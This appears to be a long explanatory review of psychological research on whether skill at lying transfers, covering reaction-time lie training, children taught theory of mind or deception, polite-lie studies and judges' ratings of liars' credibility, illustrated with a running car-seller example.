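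Students answered 72 questions about their day. During training, one group always lied on half of these, the practised questions, one group always told the truth on them, and the control group did each half the time. On the other 36 questions, everyone lied half the time throughout. The frequent liars therefore lied on 75% of the training questions, the control group on 50% and the frequent truth-tellers on 25%. A fifth of the trials showed only the word "yes" or "no", and students had to press the matching key whatever the colour. This stopped them from treating the task as a game of swapping the keys.

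| Lie effect (ms) | Frequent liars (75%) | Control group (50%) | Frequent truth-tellers (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised questions, before training | 111 | 226 | 189 |
| Practised questions, after training | 24 | 131 | 269 |
| Other questions, before training | 222 | 148 | 163 |
| Other questions, during training | 53 | 145 | 239 |
| Other questions, after training | 180 | 171 | 127 |

During training, the frequent liars found lying easier even on the other questions. When everyone went back to lying half the time, the groups differed only on the practised questions.

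The figures of 24, 131 and 269 ms make the lasting effect look stronger than it is. The frequent liars already had the smallest lie effect on the practised questions before training. It fell by 87 ms, but the control group's fell by 95 ms, and the groups ended up far apart mainly because the frequent truth-tellers' lie effect rose by 80 ms. The groups' changes in response times from before to after training didn't differ significantly (p = 0.11). The error rates are better evidence of a lasting effect. Before training, the frequent liars made 4.2 percentage points more errors when lying than when telling the truth, and afterwards they made 0.6 points fewer. For the frequent truth-tellers, the gap went from zero to 4.0 points, and the difference between these changes is statistically significant.

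A transfer score like the one for text editors shows how little spread to the other questions. It divides the frequent liars' advantage over the frequent truth-tellers on the other questions by their advantage on the practised ones, counting only changes since the start:

$$\frac{(222 - 180) - (163 - 127)}{(111 - 24) - (189 - 269)} = \frac{6}{167} \approx 4\%$$

After training, the frequent liars' lie effect on the other questions was 53 ms larger than the frequent truth-tellers', but this figure is very uncertain because each group had only 14 people. The reported spread of the scores gives a rough 95% interval from 235 ms larger to 129 ms smaller. A real difference of 129 ms in the liars' favour would be about half the gap on the practised questions, so the experiment can't rule out a fair amount of transfer. Van Bockstaele and colleagues warn that their groups were too small to detect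 modest effects.

Even so, this is the closest laboratory test of whether practice at lying generalises. The researchers chose at random which students practised lying, so the groups shouldn't differ in honesty or talent. The practised and unpractised questions were of the same kind, and the researchers swapped the two sets between students to even out any difference in difficulty. The transfer they tested, from lying about a newspaper to lying about a glass of water, is about as near as transfer can be.

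But the other questions weren't new. By the final test, everyone had answered each of them several times, lying as often as telling the truth. People may find it harder to lie in response to a question they have answered both ways than to one they have never seen, and the experimenters didn't include any unseen questions. The training was also short, with each practised question coming up six times, whereas a seller may have denied the same gearbox fault hundreds of times.

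The result fits the idea that people memorise answers to particular questions. Such an advantage would carry over to the charity sale in case B, but not to the family's new questions in case C.

### Readiness to lie

If the frequent liars hadn't acquired a general skill, something else must have made lying easier for them on every question during training. Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) tested two explanations in *When deception becomes easy*.

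Task switching may partly explain why lying seems to get easier with practice. People are slower when they change from one task to another, and someone who lies most of the time usually has to switch to tell the truth. In an experiment with 121 students, the measured lies and truths alternated strictly, so every group switched equally often. The extra time needed to lie rather than tell the truth no longer differed significantly between groups (88 ms for frequent liars, 95 ms for the control group and 57 ms for frequent truth-tellers). The groups still differed in how much higher their error rates were when lying, at 1.5, 3.9 and 7.2 percentage points respectively.

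The other explanation is that people who mostly lie keep the aim of lying in mind, while people who mostly tell the truth lose sight of it. In a second experiment, with 68 students, the word "LIE" or "TRUTH" appeared for a second before half of the questions:

| Lie effect (ms) | Frequent liars | Control group | Frequent truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 16 | 197 | 311 |
| With the cue | 166 | 161 | 126 |

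With the cue, the groups did about equally well, which suggests the frequent liars had been better prepared to lie but no more skilled at it. The cue also gave people time to get ready for a switch, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

The average times behind the table show another problem. Without the cue, the frequent liars lied 98 ms faster than the control group, but they also told the truth 82 ms slower. Nearly half of the improvement in their lie effect therefore came from slower truth-telling. That might help someone beat a lie detector that compares lies with truths, but it's hard to call it skill at lying.

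The seller may be less ready to lie at home than at work. On the forecourt, awkward questions come one after another and the seller expects to lie. A family evening is mostly honest talk, with one question about a hospital letter. This resembles the situation of the frequent truth-tellers, for whom lying was hardest. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest that interrogators could exploit this by asking suspects many questions with checkable answers, so that any lie interrupts a run of truthful ones.

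### Practice at overriding a habit

If lying means holding back an automatic answer, practice at holding back some other automatic response might make lying easier. In *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021) tested this with 64 students in Bologna. The students saw the word "lie" or "truth" and then a statement such as "Bees produce ricotta", and pressed a key to call it true or false. Each student did this before and after one of four activities, with 16 students per activity.

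The critical group practised a task in which a square appeared on the left or right of the screen and they had to press the key on the opposite side. People naturally press the key on the same side, so the group had to override that habit 150 times. A second group pressed the key on the same side, a third responded to the colour of a square in the middle, and a fourth waited for five minutes.

| Activity between the tests | Lie effect before (ms) | Lie effect after (ms) | Reduction (ms) |
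|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the key on the opposite side | 584 | 392 | 192 |
| Pressing the key on the same side | 543 | 476 | 67 |
| Responding to colour | 591 | 452 | 139 |
| Waiting | 539 | 418 | 121 |

Mazzuca and colleagues conclude that practice at overriding a habit made lying easier, because only the group that practised this had a statistically significant reduction. But a significant result in one group and non-significant results in the other three don't show that the groups differ. Students who did nothing for five minutes also improved by 121 ms, probably because they had already done the task once.

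The reduction of 192 ms is 83 ms larger than the other groups' average of 109 ms, but the difference could easily be chance. Its 95% interval is about −90 to 260 ms, based on a rough calculation from the reported test statistics. Each statistic is a group's reduction divided by its margin of uncertainty. In the full statistical model of all the data, the change in the lie effect also did not differ significantly between groups. The difference was significant in a simpler version, which the researchers preferred because it fitted almost as well with fewer terms. But that version leaves out separate terms for simpler patterns, such as everyone's lie effect shrinking with repetition, and omitting them can make the groups appear to differ.

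A 2009 experiment by Osman and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction. After practising deceptive answers, people did better on the difficult trials of the Stroop task, in which they name ink colours. If both results held up, lying and other kinds of self-control would share a trainable part, but the trials of brain training are a reason for caution.

### Prepared lies and unexpected questions

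Outside the laboratory, liars mostly practise by preparing a story. Hu and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Walczyk and colleagues in which people who had time to prepare and rehearse their lies answered faster than those who did not.

Foerster and colleagues (2017) gave people a false alibi for a mission they had carried out. Fradera, a writer for the British Psychological Society, reports that people then answered questions about the mission more slowly when telling the truth than when lying. So a prepared story can make lying faster than telling the truth, at least about the events it covers.

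Interviewers can use this narrowness to detect lies. Suchotzki and colleagues cite studies in which unexpected questions, or requests to tell the story backwards, caused more trouble for liars than for truth-tellers and made the lies easier for observers to spot. A seller who lies smoothly about the gearbox faces the same difficulty when a buyer asks which garage last looked at it.

A difference of a few hundred milliseconds may not matter in conversation. Two older meta-analyses of interviews found almost no difference in how quickly liars and truth-tellers responded (0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations). Researchers in those studies often timed responses with stopwatches, and people didn't have to answer as fast as they could. Someone buying a car doesn't time the seller's answers precisely either.

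### Lies told for no purpose

In the training experiments, people lied because the labels were blue or the instructions required it. They didn't have to convince anyone, and a clumsy lie had no consequences. Lying involves holding back the truth, inventing a story and watching the listener, and pressing "no" exercises only the first of these skills.

In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) had people name the colour of a square or claim it was a different colour. The gap between lying and truth-telling was smaller when people chose for themselves whether to lie than when the experimenter decided. It was larger when there were two or three possible lies than when there was only one. The Sheffield test uses yes-or-no questions, which allow only one lie, so practising on it can't make anyone better at choosing between several.

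The closest evidence about purpose comes from comparing experiments. Suchotzki and colleagues found a smaller lie effect when researchers had urged people to lie convincingly, perhaps because motivated people try harder or deliberately slow down their true answers. The lie effect in the six experiments that also offered a reward did not differ significantly from that in the others. But these comparisons concern how much people wanted to succeed, and none of the experiments trained people to lie for one reason and tested them on lying for another.

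With a small change, the 2012 experiment could test whether skill at lying carries over from one purpose to another. During training, students would earn ten cents for each quick and accurate lie. In the final test, half of the trained students would keep earning money for themselves, and the other half would earn the same amount for a charity. Untrained students would take the final test under both conditions for comparison.

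If the trained students kept the same advantage over the untrained ones whoever got the money, changing the purpose would not have made their training less useful. If the advantage shrank when the money went to the charity, the experimenters could compare that drop with the drop on the other questions, where the purpose stayed the same and only the lie changed. A real test would need far more than 14 students in each group. It should also include questions nobody has seen before, because a liar at home will face those too.

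## Teaching children to deceive for gain, for politeness and for fun

The adults in the lie tests had been lying since childhood, so practice could only make them quicker at something they already did. Most children don't work out how to deceive people until they are about three and a half, so researchers can find children who don't yet deceive, teach them something, and see which kinds of deception follow. Psychologists have done this with games played to win sweets, disappointing presents and practical jokes.

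### Lying to win sweets

Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, taught three-year-olds about other people's minds and then watched whether they started to lie. The children first played a game, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. Each child picked a favourite sticker and had to win ten sweets to keep it. The child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where it was and always looked under the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win only by pointing to the empty cup.

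The team kept the 42 children who had pointed to the right cup all ten times and randomly assigned each child to one of two kinds of training, given in six sessions on alternate days. One group learned about beliefs. For example, a child saw a pencil box, guessed that it held pencils and found that it didn't. The child then had to say what someone who hadn't looked inside would think was in it. The control group did exercises about quantities.

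After the training, the first group began to deceive consistently in the sweet game. The control group was significantly less inclined to do so, and the difference lasted for more than a month.

Learning about pencil boxes is quite different from tricking an adult out of a sweet, but the researchers found transfer between them even against an active control group. Trials of chess and brain training mostly found no such transfer when compared with active control groups. The training probably transferred because the children had learned one particular idea, that other people can believe something false, which is useful in the game.

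Children may not need this idea to win. A child who loses a sweet every time they point to the full cup may just learn to point to the other one, as they would learn which of two buttons opens a box. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days*, Ding, Heyman and colleagues (2018) let children who were not quite three play ten rounds a day for ten days without teaching them anything. At first the children showed little or no ability to deceive, but by the tenth day most were doing it systematically. According to Heyman, some children worked it out on the first day, while others were still losing on the last.

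Children with better theory of mind worked it out sooner, which suggests that they weren't only learning which cup earns a reward. But so did children with better executive function (abilities such as self-control and working memory that people use to pursue a goal), and they might learn any rule faster. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review by Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2021), describes a similar game from which researchers removed the opponent, leaving nobody to deceive. Autistic players did no better without an opponent, and the researchers concluded that the difficulty might lie mainly in executive function.

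The sweet game is also a very easy kind of deception. Unlike someone selling a bad car, the child is always believed, finds out within seconds whether the lie worked, and can lie by pointing, which gives little away.

### Does learning to lie make children cleverer?

In a second training experiment, Ding, Heyman and others taught children to deceive and then tested their other abilities. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* reports that 42 children, who were about 40 months old on average and could not yet deceive, played a game on four consecutive days. They hid a treat such as popcorn in one hand, and an adult chose whichever hand they indicated. The researchers taught one group how to fool the adult, while the other group played the same game without the lesson.

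The children who learned to deceive improved significantly on tests of theory of mind and executive function, while the control group did not. The researchers called this the first evidence that learning to deceive improves young children's thinking. If they are right, the result is an exception to the disappointing findings for chess and memory games, and it supports the idea that lying builds abilities that help with every other lie.

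The control group is better than the ones in many trials, because its children played against an adult for as many days as the trained children did. But the control children didn't know the trick, so they probably lost most of their treats, and four days of losing might make a three-year-old less keen to try hard on a test. A stricter control group would learn to win a game that involves no deception.

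Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, note that the final tests took place the day after the training ended. The gain in theory of mind may have been a temporary effect of spending four days thinking about what the adult believed. They also tested 104 preschool children three times, four months apart. Children who understood false beliefs better lied more in a sticker game at later tests, but lying more did not predict better understanding later.

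In Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, 97 children took similar tests over about eight months. Their average score for lying rose from 4.6 to 8.4 out of 10. Children who lied more did not gain more in self-control or working memory, and those who lied more at the second test improved less at predicting how a person with a mistaken belief would feel. The two studies reached different conclusions about which part of theory of mind comes first. Zhao and colleagues found that children who understood that other people want different things lied more later, but they found no link between understanding false beliefs and later lying.

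Neither team taught children to deceive, so these studies can't refute the 2018 result. But they make it less likely that tricking an adult for a few days has a lasting effect on a child's mind. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with more children and test them again after a few months.

### Praising an unwanted gift

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, trained older children and tested them on prosocial lies, which benefit or spare the listener. The usual test uses an unwanted gift. Children at a primary school in Shaoxing, China, ranked possible gifts ranging from comic books and snacks to a rubbish bag and a crumpled piece of paper. Later, a second researcher gave each child a box containing one of the worst items, said she had chosen it herself, and left the room. When she came back, she asked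 how the child liked it.

A child who praised the gift got one point, plus a second for believable answers to questions such as what they planned to do with it. The first researcher then returned and asked again, and every child said they would prefer something else.

The researchers excluded 35 of the 115 children because they told the polite lie straight away, and another 14 because they missed some of the training or the second test. The remaining 66, aged 9 and 10, had four weekly 40-minute lessons. One group read stories about people misunderstanding, persuading, bluffing or teasing each other. They discussed what each character thought and what someone could say to change another character's mind, and wrote similar stories. The control group read and discussed stories about physical events, such as a snowman melting overnight.

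| Average score | Before the lessons | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding story characters (0 to 8), trained group | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Understanding story characters (0 to 8), control group | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Polite lying (0 to 2), trained group | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Polite lying (0 to 2), control group | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

These averages and the spread of the scores imply that about 13 of the 32 trained children told the polite lie two weeks after the lessons, compared with about 4 of the 34 in the control group. After six months, the trained children had lost their advantage, because fewer of them lied (about 6) and more of the control group did (about 8).

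In both groups, nearly all the children who lied gave believable answers to the follow-up questions, so the lessons changed how many children lied much more than how well they lied. After four weeks of talking about other people's feelings, a child who could already lie convincingly may see a reason to praise a rubbish bag.

The gain in understanding is also less impressive than it looks. The test stories were the training stories with new characters and objects, and an answer got full marks only if it mentioned what a character thought or felt. Children who had practised writing such answers for a month would score higher even if they understood people no better. This may be why their scores fell all the way back. The trained group was about 2.4 standard deviations ahead on the stories but only about 0.7 ahead on polite lying about the gift.

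Another weakness is that all the trained children were in one class with one teacher, and all the control children were in another class with a different teacher. Any difference between the teachers would look like an effect of the lessons. The control group also did no writing or vocabulary exercises. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and recommend repeating the study with more children.

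### One understanding, two purposes

Together, the experiments suggest that lies told for different purposes depend on understanding other minds. This understanding led three-year-olds to cheat an adult out of sweets and nine-year-olds to spare an adult's feelings. Training in empathy, meaning the sharing of other people's emotions, did not have the same effect in one experiment. In *Testing Causal Effects of Empathy on Children's Prosociality in Politeness Dilemmas*, Thiede, Stengelin and colleagues (2023) raised the empathy of German children aged 5 to 8, but the children were no more likely to call a bad drawing good.

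Larger studies without training suggest the same. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children and found that those with better theory of mind lied more or better, with a correlation of 0.23. The link was about as strong for prosocial lies as for antisocial ones. Sai, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children*, found a correlation with lying of 0.17 for theory of mind in 47 papers, and 0.13 for executive function.

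These correlations are small. The shared element, theory of mind, accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the differences between children in lying, which leaves a lot of room for other influences, including how willing a child is to lie. In Lee and Imuta's analysis, the link was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lying spontaneously, which would make sense if theory of mind mattered more for skill than for willingness.

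These experiments don't show that practice at one kind of lie helps with another, because no child practised lying for gain and then faced an unwanted gift, or the reverse. The two groups were also six years apart in age and learned from different materials. The researchers had directly taught the understanding that served both purposes.

Gao and colleagues may have found transfer from lies for gain to lies for politeness, though they didn't set out to test for it. They removed a story about a white lie from the lessons because it was too much like the gift test, but in four of the eight remaining stories, someone misleads others to get something. In one, a girl who wants a turn on a swing tells her friend that the friend's mother needs her at home. In another, a rich beggar claims to have no money for food. Children who discussed the stories were then more likely to tell a lie that spared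 someone's feelings. However, the children only read and wrote about lies, and the researchers didn't test which stories made the difference.

The effect may also be limited to children. Adults who sell cars already understand that other people can believe something false, so selling cars can't teach them this. If this understanding is the main thing that lies for different purposes share, nearly every adult has it, whether or not they are practised at deception. The car seller's advantage in hiding an illness (case C) would then have to come from something else, such as a steadier face or less fear of getting caught.

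Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults*, changed the purpose of a deception but kept the method the same, as in case B, the charity sale. They had 120 four-year-olds play the cup game with stickers. In the competitive version, the child won a sticker if the adult guessed wrong. In the cooperative version, the child hid two stickers, and the child and the adult each won one if the adult guessed wrong. In both versions, the child had to point to the empty cup.

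Younger four-year-olds won more stickers in the cooperative version, while older ones did equally well in both. Success rose from 61% in the first round to 77% in the fourth, at a similar rate in both versions. Children's memory of the game and performance on a separate self-control test did not differ between the versions, so the researchers concluded that the shared goal helped children use their theory of mind. Adults showed the same advantage for cooperation in an online game, even after the researchers allowed for how people felt about deceiving.

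Purpose can affect how well a beginner deceives, but in Tsoi and colleagues' study the effect had gone by the time children turned five. The researchers added the comparison between younger and older children after registering their plan, so it needs checking with new participants. Each child also played only one version, so the result doesn't show whether a child who had learned to trick an adult for selfish reasons could do it for shared ones.

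Four-year-olds would suit a direct test, because many of them are just learning to deceive. Researchers could select children who neither point to the empty cup nor praise a bad present, teach some of them to win sweets by deceiving, and teach the others to win a game with no deception in it. Then each child would unwrap a present and find a rubbish bag. If more of the children taught to deceive praised it, practice at deceiving for gain would have carried over to lying out of politeness.

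### Playing tricks on the family

Some psychologists teach deception to autistic children, many of whom find it harder than other children do. Their aims include helping children keep a secret, bluff in a game or avoid hurting a friend. In *Teaching children with autism to tell socially appropriate lies*, Bergstrom, Najdowski and colleagues (2016) used rules, role-play and feedback to teach three children to tell polite lies about an unwanted gift or an unflattering change in someone's appearance. The children then told such lies to new people, and about new gifts and appearances. Bagnall and colleagues note that the types of situation were the same, and that it's unclear whether the children understood more or had learned a routine.

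St. Clair, Massoudi and colleagues (2024), in *Making Deception Fun*, tried to teach something more flexible. Their four learners, aged 8 to 16, already wanted to play tricks on people but did it badly. A learner might giggle throughout or hide with most of their body in view. Because the learners were already willing, this is one of the few studies in which an improvement is hard to explain by a change in willingness.

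To score full marks, a learner had to describe the trick and what the other person would wrongly believe, carry it out, keep a straight face and reveal the joke at the end. The experimenter explained the rules, demonstrated some tricks and let the learner practise. In the second phase, a trick counted only if the learner had never played it before, or had never played it on that person. Learners could tell a parent that the toilet was overflowing, jump out of a cupboard, swap the contents of the sock and underwear drawers or hide the salt before dinner.

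After each trick, the experimenter asked the victim whether they had really fallen for it and, if not, what had given it away. Family members noticed signs that an experimenter would have missed. This precise feedback may explain much of the children's progress.

Before training, the learners scored between 0% and 50%. Three eventually reached 100%, and the fourth averaged 90% in the second phase. The study had no comparison group, but each learner's scores rose soon after their training began, so coincidence is unlikely. The learners also invented tricks that nobody had taught them. Variety probably helped them do this, as it helped Gick and Holyoak's students when they compared two stories with the same solution.

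The transfer was from one playful trick to another. The researchers taught the purpose of tricks along with the method. Learners had to explain why a trick was nice or mean and heard that tricks are for fun, so they might think of these skills as being for jokes. Keeping a straight face would be just as useful when politely praising an ugly jumper, but the researchers collected no data on other kinds of deception and say any benefit there is speculative.

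Other research on autistic children shows that people can be poor at one kind of deception and capable of another. In four of the studies that Bagnall and colleagues reviewed, autistic children were less likely than other children to succeed at hide-and-seek games like the one with the cups. In other studies, researchers left children alone with a forbidden object and later asked whether they had looked at it. Many autistic children looked and then denied it, from half of one group of 16 to 93% of a group of 15. In one study, most of the autistic children also told polite lies about a bad gift, as convincingly as the other children did. The games and the everyday lies differ in difficulty as well as purpose, since denying something takes less planning than sending an opponent to the wrong place.

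### Permission to lie

All the experiments with cups assume that a child who points to the full cup doesn't know how to deceive, but the child might know how and think it wrong. In *The Permission Paradox*, Tan, Ding and Heyman (2026) tried to remove that concern by having an adult tell children that lying was all right. Across three studies of 279 Singaporean children aged 3 to 6, they expected permission to make more children lie, but fewer did.

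In *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* (Hedrih, 2026), children played for stickers under the usual rules. Before the main game, the experimenter told about half of them, "Usually it is bad to give someone the wrong answer", and added that in this game they could give a right or a wrong answer and say whatever they wanted to win. The experimenter did not say this to the others. Children in both groups lied in 60% to 80% of rounds, but in the first study, with 124 children, those given permission lied less.

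In the second study, with 99 children, the researchers' planned analysis found no significant difference. A difference appeared only when they adjusted for how often each child had lied in the practice rounds. They then registered that method in advance for a third study, of 56 five- and six-year-olds, and found the effect again. This is reasonable evidence that the effect is real, though the third study was small.

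Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction reminded children that lying is bad, or that children took it for a secret test of their honesty. Hedrih offers a non-moral explanation. A child who hears the adult mention wrong answers may conclude that the adult now expects one, so telling the truth would be more likely to mislead the adult. If so, some of the children who pointed to the full cup were thinking harder about what the opponent expected than those who pointed to the empty one.

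The number of lies a child tells in these games does not measure skill alone. Children's moral views of lying also vary with the purpose of the lie. Children as young as 3 or 4 judge prosocial lies more kindly than antisocial ones, according to earlier research summarised in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, a study of Chinese children aged 4 and 5, reports that when a lie would benefit both players, children's actions matched what they said they would do. When only the child would gain, children may say they would tell the truth and then lie for the reward.

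If a researcher taught children to lie for sweets and then counted their polite lies, the number could therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to skill. A better test would ask every child to praise the gift, just as experimenters in the adult studies tell people when to lie. Strangers would then watch videos of the children and judge which ones really liked their gifts.

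## Whether good liars and frequent liars are so in every situation

Psychologists have also shown strangers videos of adults to find out whether someone who is convincing about one thing is convincing about another. These studies compare the same people in different situations without giving them any practice, so they can show whether a car seller is likely to be as believable at home as at work, but not whether years of selling made the seller believable. Other researchers have studied willingness to cheat in the same way, by tempting the same people on several occasions.

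### The same men in two interrogations

Frank and Ekman (2004), in *Appearing Truthful Generalizes Across Different Deception Situations*, interrogated men about a theft and then about an opinion. Ommundsen (2004), in *Bli trodd på sitt «ærlige ansikt»*, a Norwegian summary of the experiment, describes the procedure. Half of the 40 men, who were aged 18 to 28, took a wallet containing $50 from a waiting room and then denied it to an interviewer. If the interviewer believed them, they could keep the money. If not, they would lose both the $50 and their fee for taking part, and spend an hour in a small, cold room with unpleasant noise. The other 20 men left the wallet alone and denied the theft truthfully, with the same reward and the same threat. (The experimenters never carried out the punishment.)

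Each man then talked about a public issue he had strong views on, such as the death penalty. Those who had lied about the wallet had to claim the opposite of what they believed, while the others gave their real opinions. Reward and punishment again depended on whether the interviewer believed them.

Separate groups of students watched the two sets of videos and judged who was telling the truth. The more students who believed a man about the wallet, the more in the other group tended to believe him about his opinion, and Frank and Ekman describe this correlation as high. Ommundsen writes that the students judged the men almost identically in the two situations.

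The researchers showed other people only part of the material to find out what the students were responding to. Photographs of the men's faces did not produce the same judgements, so face shape wasn't responsible. Sound alone and videos showing only silhouettes produced little agreement. The men behaved consistently in face, body and voice, but the students' judgements seemed to follow only the movements of the face.

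According to Ommundsen, the same men lied in both interviews. If the students could tell liars from truth-tellers at all, they would have rated the liars lower both times, and this alone would produce some correlation. This effect probably explains only a little of the observed correlation, because observers in such experiments do little better than guessing.

The men also had the same purpose in both interviews, which was to get the reward and avoid the cold room. The experiment changed what they lied about but not why. Case B is the reverse, since the seller tells buyers the same lies but now does so to raise money for charity. The experiment is more relevant to case C, where the seller hides an illness from family, because it suggests that people look about equally honest when the subject changes. However, the men faced strangers both times, whereas the seller's family knows how the seller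 normally looks.

### Believable people and unreadable people

Frank and Ekman measured how often observers believed each man, whether or not he was lying, rather than how well they could tell his lies from his truths. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, call the first measure credibility and the second detectability. They define credibility as the percentage of judges who think a speaker is telling the truth, and detectability as the percentage who judge the speaker correctly. The table shows how the two measures differ for three invented speakers who each tell as many lies as truths.

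| Speaker | Truths believed | Lies believed | Credibility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks honest | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Looks shifty | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Gives lies away | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Suppose listeners believe an honest-looking speaker 70% of the time and a shifty-looking one 40% of the time, whether or not the speaker is lying. Their lies are equally hard to tell from their truths, but the honest-looking speaker gets away with more of them. Credibility is therefore useful for predicting how often someone's lies will succeed, but detectability is more useful for judging whether someone has learned to lie, because an honest face makes true statements just as much more believable.

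Law and colleagues report figures from the largest meta-analysis of judgements about whether someone is lying, by Bond and DePaulo, which covered 12,704 judges and 6,060 speakers. On a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (perfect consistency), speakers' credibility scored 0.75 and their detectability 0.67, while judges' ability to spot lies scored 0.13. In their own experiments, Law and colleagues had English-speaking students judge people speaking German, then gave German speakers a similar task. In both, the outcome depended more on the speaker than on the judge.

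The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks that most people are fairly good liars and that a few are so transparent that they usually give themselves away. On this view, the few bad liars raise people's accuracy at detecting lies a little above the 50% that guessing would produce. Practice could help the bad liars a lot but could do little to make the majority's lies harder to detect.

### Whether good liars catch other liars

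If lying and spotting lies draw on one ability, a person who has it might do well in many kinds of deception. In *You can't kid a kidder*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2012) tested whether the two skills share an ability. Their 51 adult participants played the same game of real and false opinions as in their later study of the Dark Triad, and the best speaker and the best judge could each win £50.

The researchers scored each speaker with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which separates how readable a person is from how believable they are:

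$$d' = z(\text{share of truths believed}) - z(\text{share of lies believed})$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. If listeners believe 60% of a speaker's truths and 50% of the lies, *d′* is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, close to the experiment's average of 0.27. The honest-looking and shifty speakers in the table both score zero. A negative score means the person's lies are more convincing than their truths.

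People who were harder to read were also better at reading others, with a correlation of −0.35. The correlation is negative because better liars had lower scores, while better judges had higher ones. Each ability accounts for about 12% of the differences in the other. With 51 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.6. Neither ability was related to empathy or, in the 31 participants tested for it, to intelligence. The researchers proposed a "deception-general" ability that varies from person to person. Wright and colleagues repeated the game with 75 people in 2015 and found a correlation of −0.47.

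"General" here means covering both lying and detecting lies, not different situations, because everyone told the same kind of lie to the same kind of listener for the same prize. A player who did well in the game might still fail to hide an illness. The correlation could also arise because some people tried harder for both prizes.

Frank and Ekman's earlier article, *The ability to detect deceit generalizes*, has a similar limit, though it does compare two situations. In it, 48 observers judged men lying about a theft and other men lying about their opinions, and those who did better with one group tended to do better with the other. That is evidence that people are consistent in how well they catch liars, but the seller needs to be good at lying.

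Levine ran a round-robin experiment, published in 2016, in which the same people again served as speakers and judges. The speakers varied more than the judges, and one liar may have been unusually transparent, but the data did not fit a single ability for both lying and detecting lies. Wright and colleagues also mention two earlier, non-interactive studies that found no relationship between the two skills.

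A larger round-robin data set helps to explain the disagreement. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, analysed 19,348 judgements by 50 people who judged one another's answers to eight questions on topics such as a favourite holiday destination. Each person had lied on about half. The judges were right 55% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each made about 390 judgements, so luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The judges therefore hardly differed in their ability to detect lies, which leaves little variation that could correlate with skill at lying.

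The judges in Wright and colleagues' 2015 game differed more. Their standard deviation was 9.4 points, and with 64 judgements each, chance alone would produce about 6. Some of the remaining variation must come from the groups judging different speakers. Perhaps playing face to face for money also brings out real differences between judges that don't appear in other tasks. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, acknowledged that other laboratories had yet to examine their result, and Levine's experiment counts against it.

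### Good liars or good lies

Listeners may believe a lie because the person lies well or because that particular lie was good. Most experiments can't separate these explanations. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, separated them by using several messages from each speaker, with more than 45,000 judgements in total.

Volz and colleagues found that differences between messages explained 21% of the variation in whether judges were right. Most of that, 16.8 percentage points, came from whether the message was true or false. Differences between speakers explained none of the variation, and differences between judges explained less than 0.01%. The study therefore found no sign that some people are harder to judge in general.

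Researchers can easily mistake differences between messages for differences in people's skill at lying. Suppose that people don't differ at all, but that the share of listeners who judge a message correctly varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With two messages from each person, the people's averages would have a standard deviation of about 14 points (20 divided by the square root of 2), and some people would look like gifted liars. With eight messages each, the standard deviation would still be about 7 points. In the data set that Levine and colleagues analysed, the speakers' averages over eight answers had a standard deviation of 8 points, which is therefore weak evidence of stable differences between people.

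Volz and colleagues' result concerns detectability, whereas Frank and Ekman measured credibility, so their findings do not necessarily conflict. Volz and colleagues did find that individuals differed in how easily judges recognised their truths compared with their lies, as we would expect if some people look honest whatever they say. Listeners correctly believe these people's truths and wrongly believe their lies, and the two effects cancel out in average accuracy.

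Whether the seller's skill carries over depends largely on whether it lies in the person or in the message. If buyers believe the claim about the new tyres because the claim itself is convincing, it will work just as well in the charity sale but be no use at home. The students who practised false answers to particular questions showed a similar limit.

### An honest manner that nobody taught

A person can have an honest manner all their life without having learned it by deceiving. Some people may look calm and open because of their temperament, or because of habits they formed in childhood while telling the truth. Frank and Ekman discuss their result in terms of the face's evolutionary importance in communication, but consistency between two interviews can't show that a trait is inborn.

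Levine reports that people who look honest to one audience also look honest to others, even in other cultures, and has identified 11 indicators that together make someone seem sincere. For most people, how honest they look is unrelated to how honest they are. People could perhaps learn any indicators that are behaviors, but we can't tell from the stability of the impression whether anyone has.

The car trade may also select for people who look honest. Sellers whom buyers distrust sell few cars and leave, so those who remain after twenty years will look more honest than average even if the job taught them nothing. Chess masters' intelligence may likewise come from selection rather than from playing chess.

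To separate manner from practice, a researcher has to test people before they start selling. Suppose the results for one recruit were as follows (the figures are invented):

| Subject of the lies | Believed before selling cars | Believed after two years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in cars, told to buyers | 65% | 70% | 5 points |
| Health, told to relatives | 65% | 66% | 1 point |

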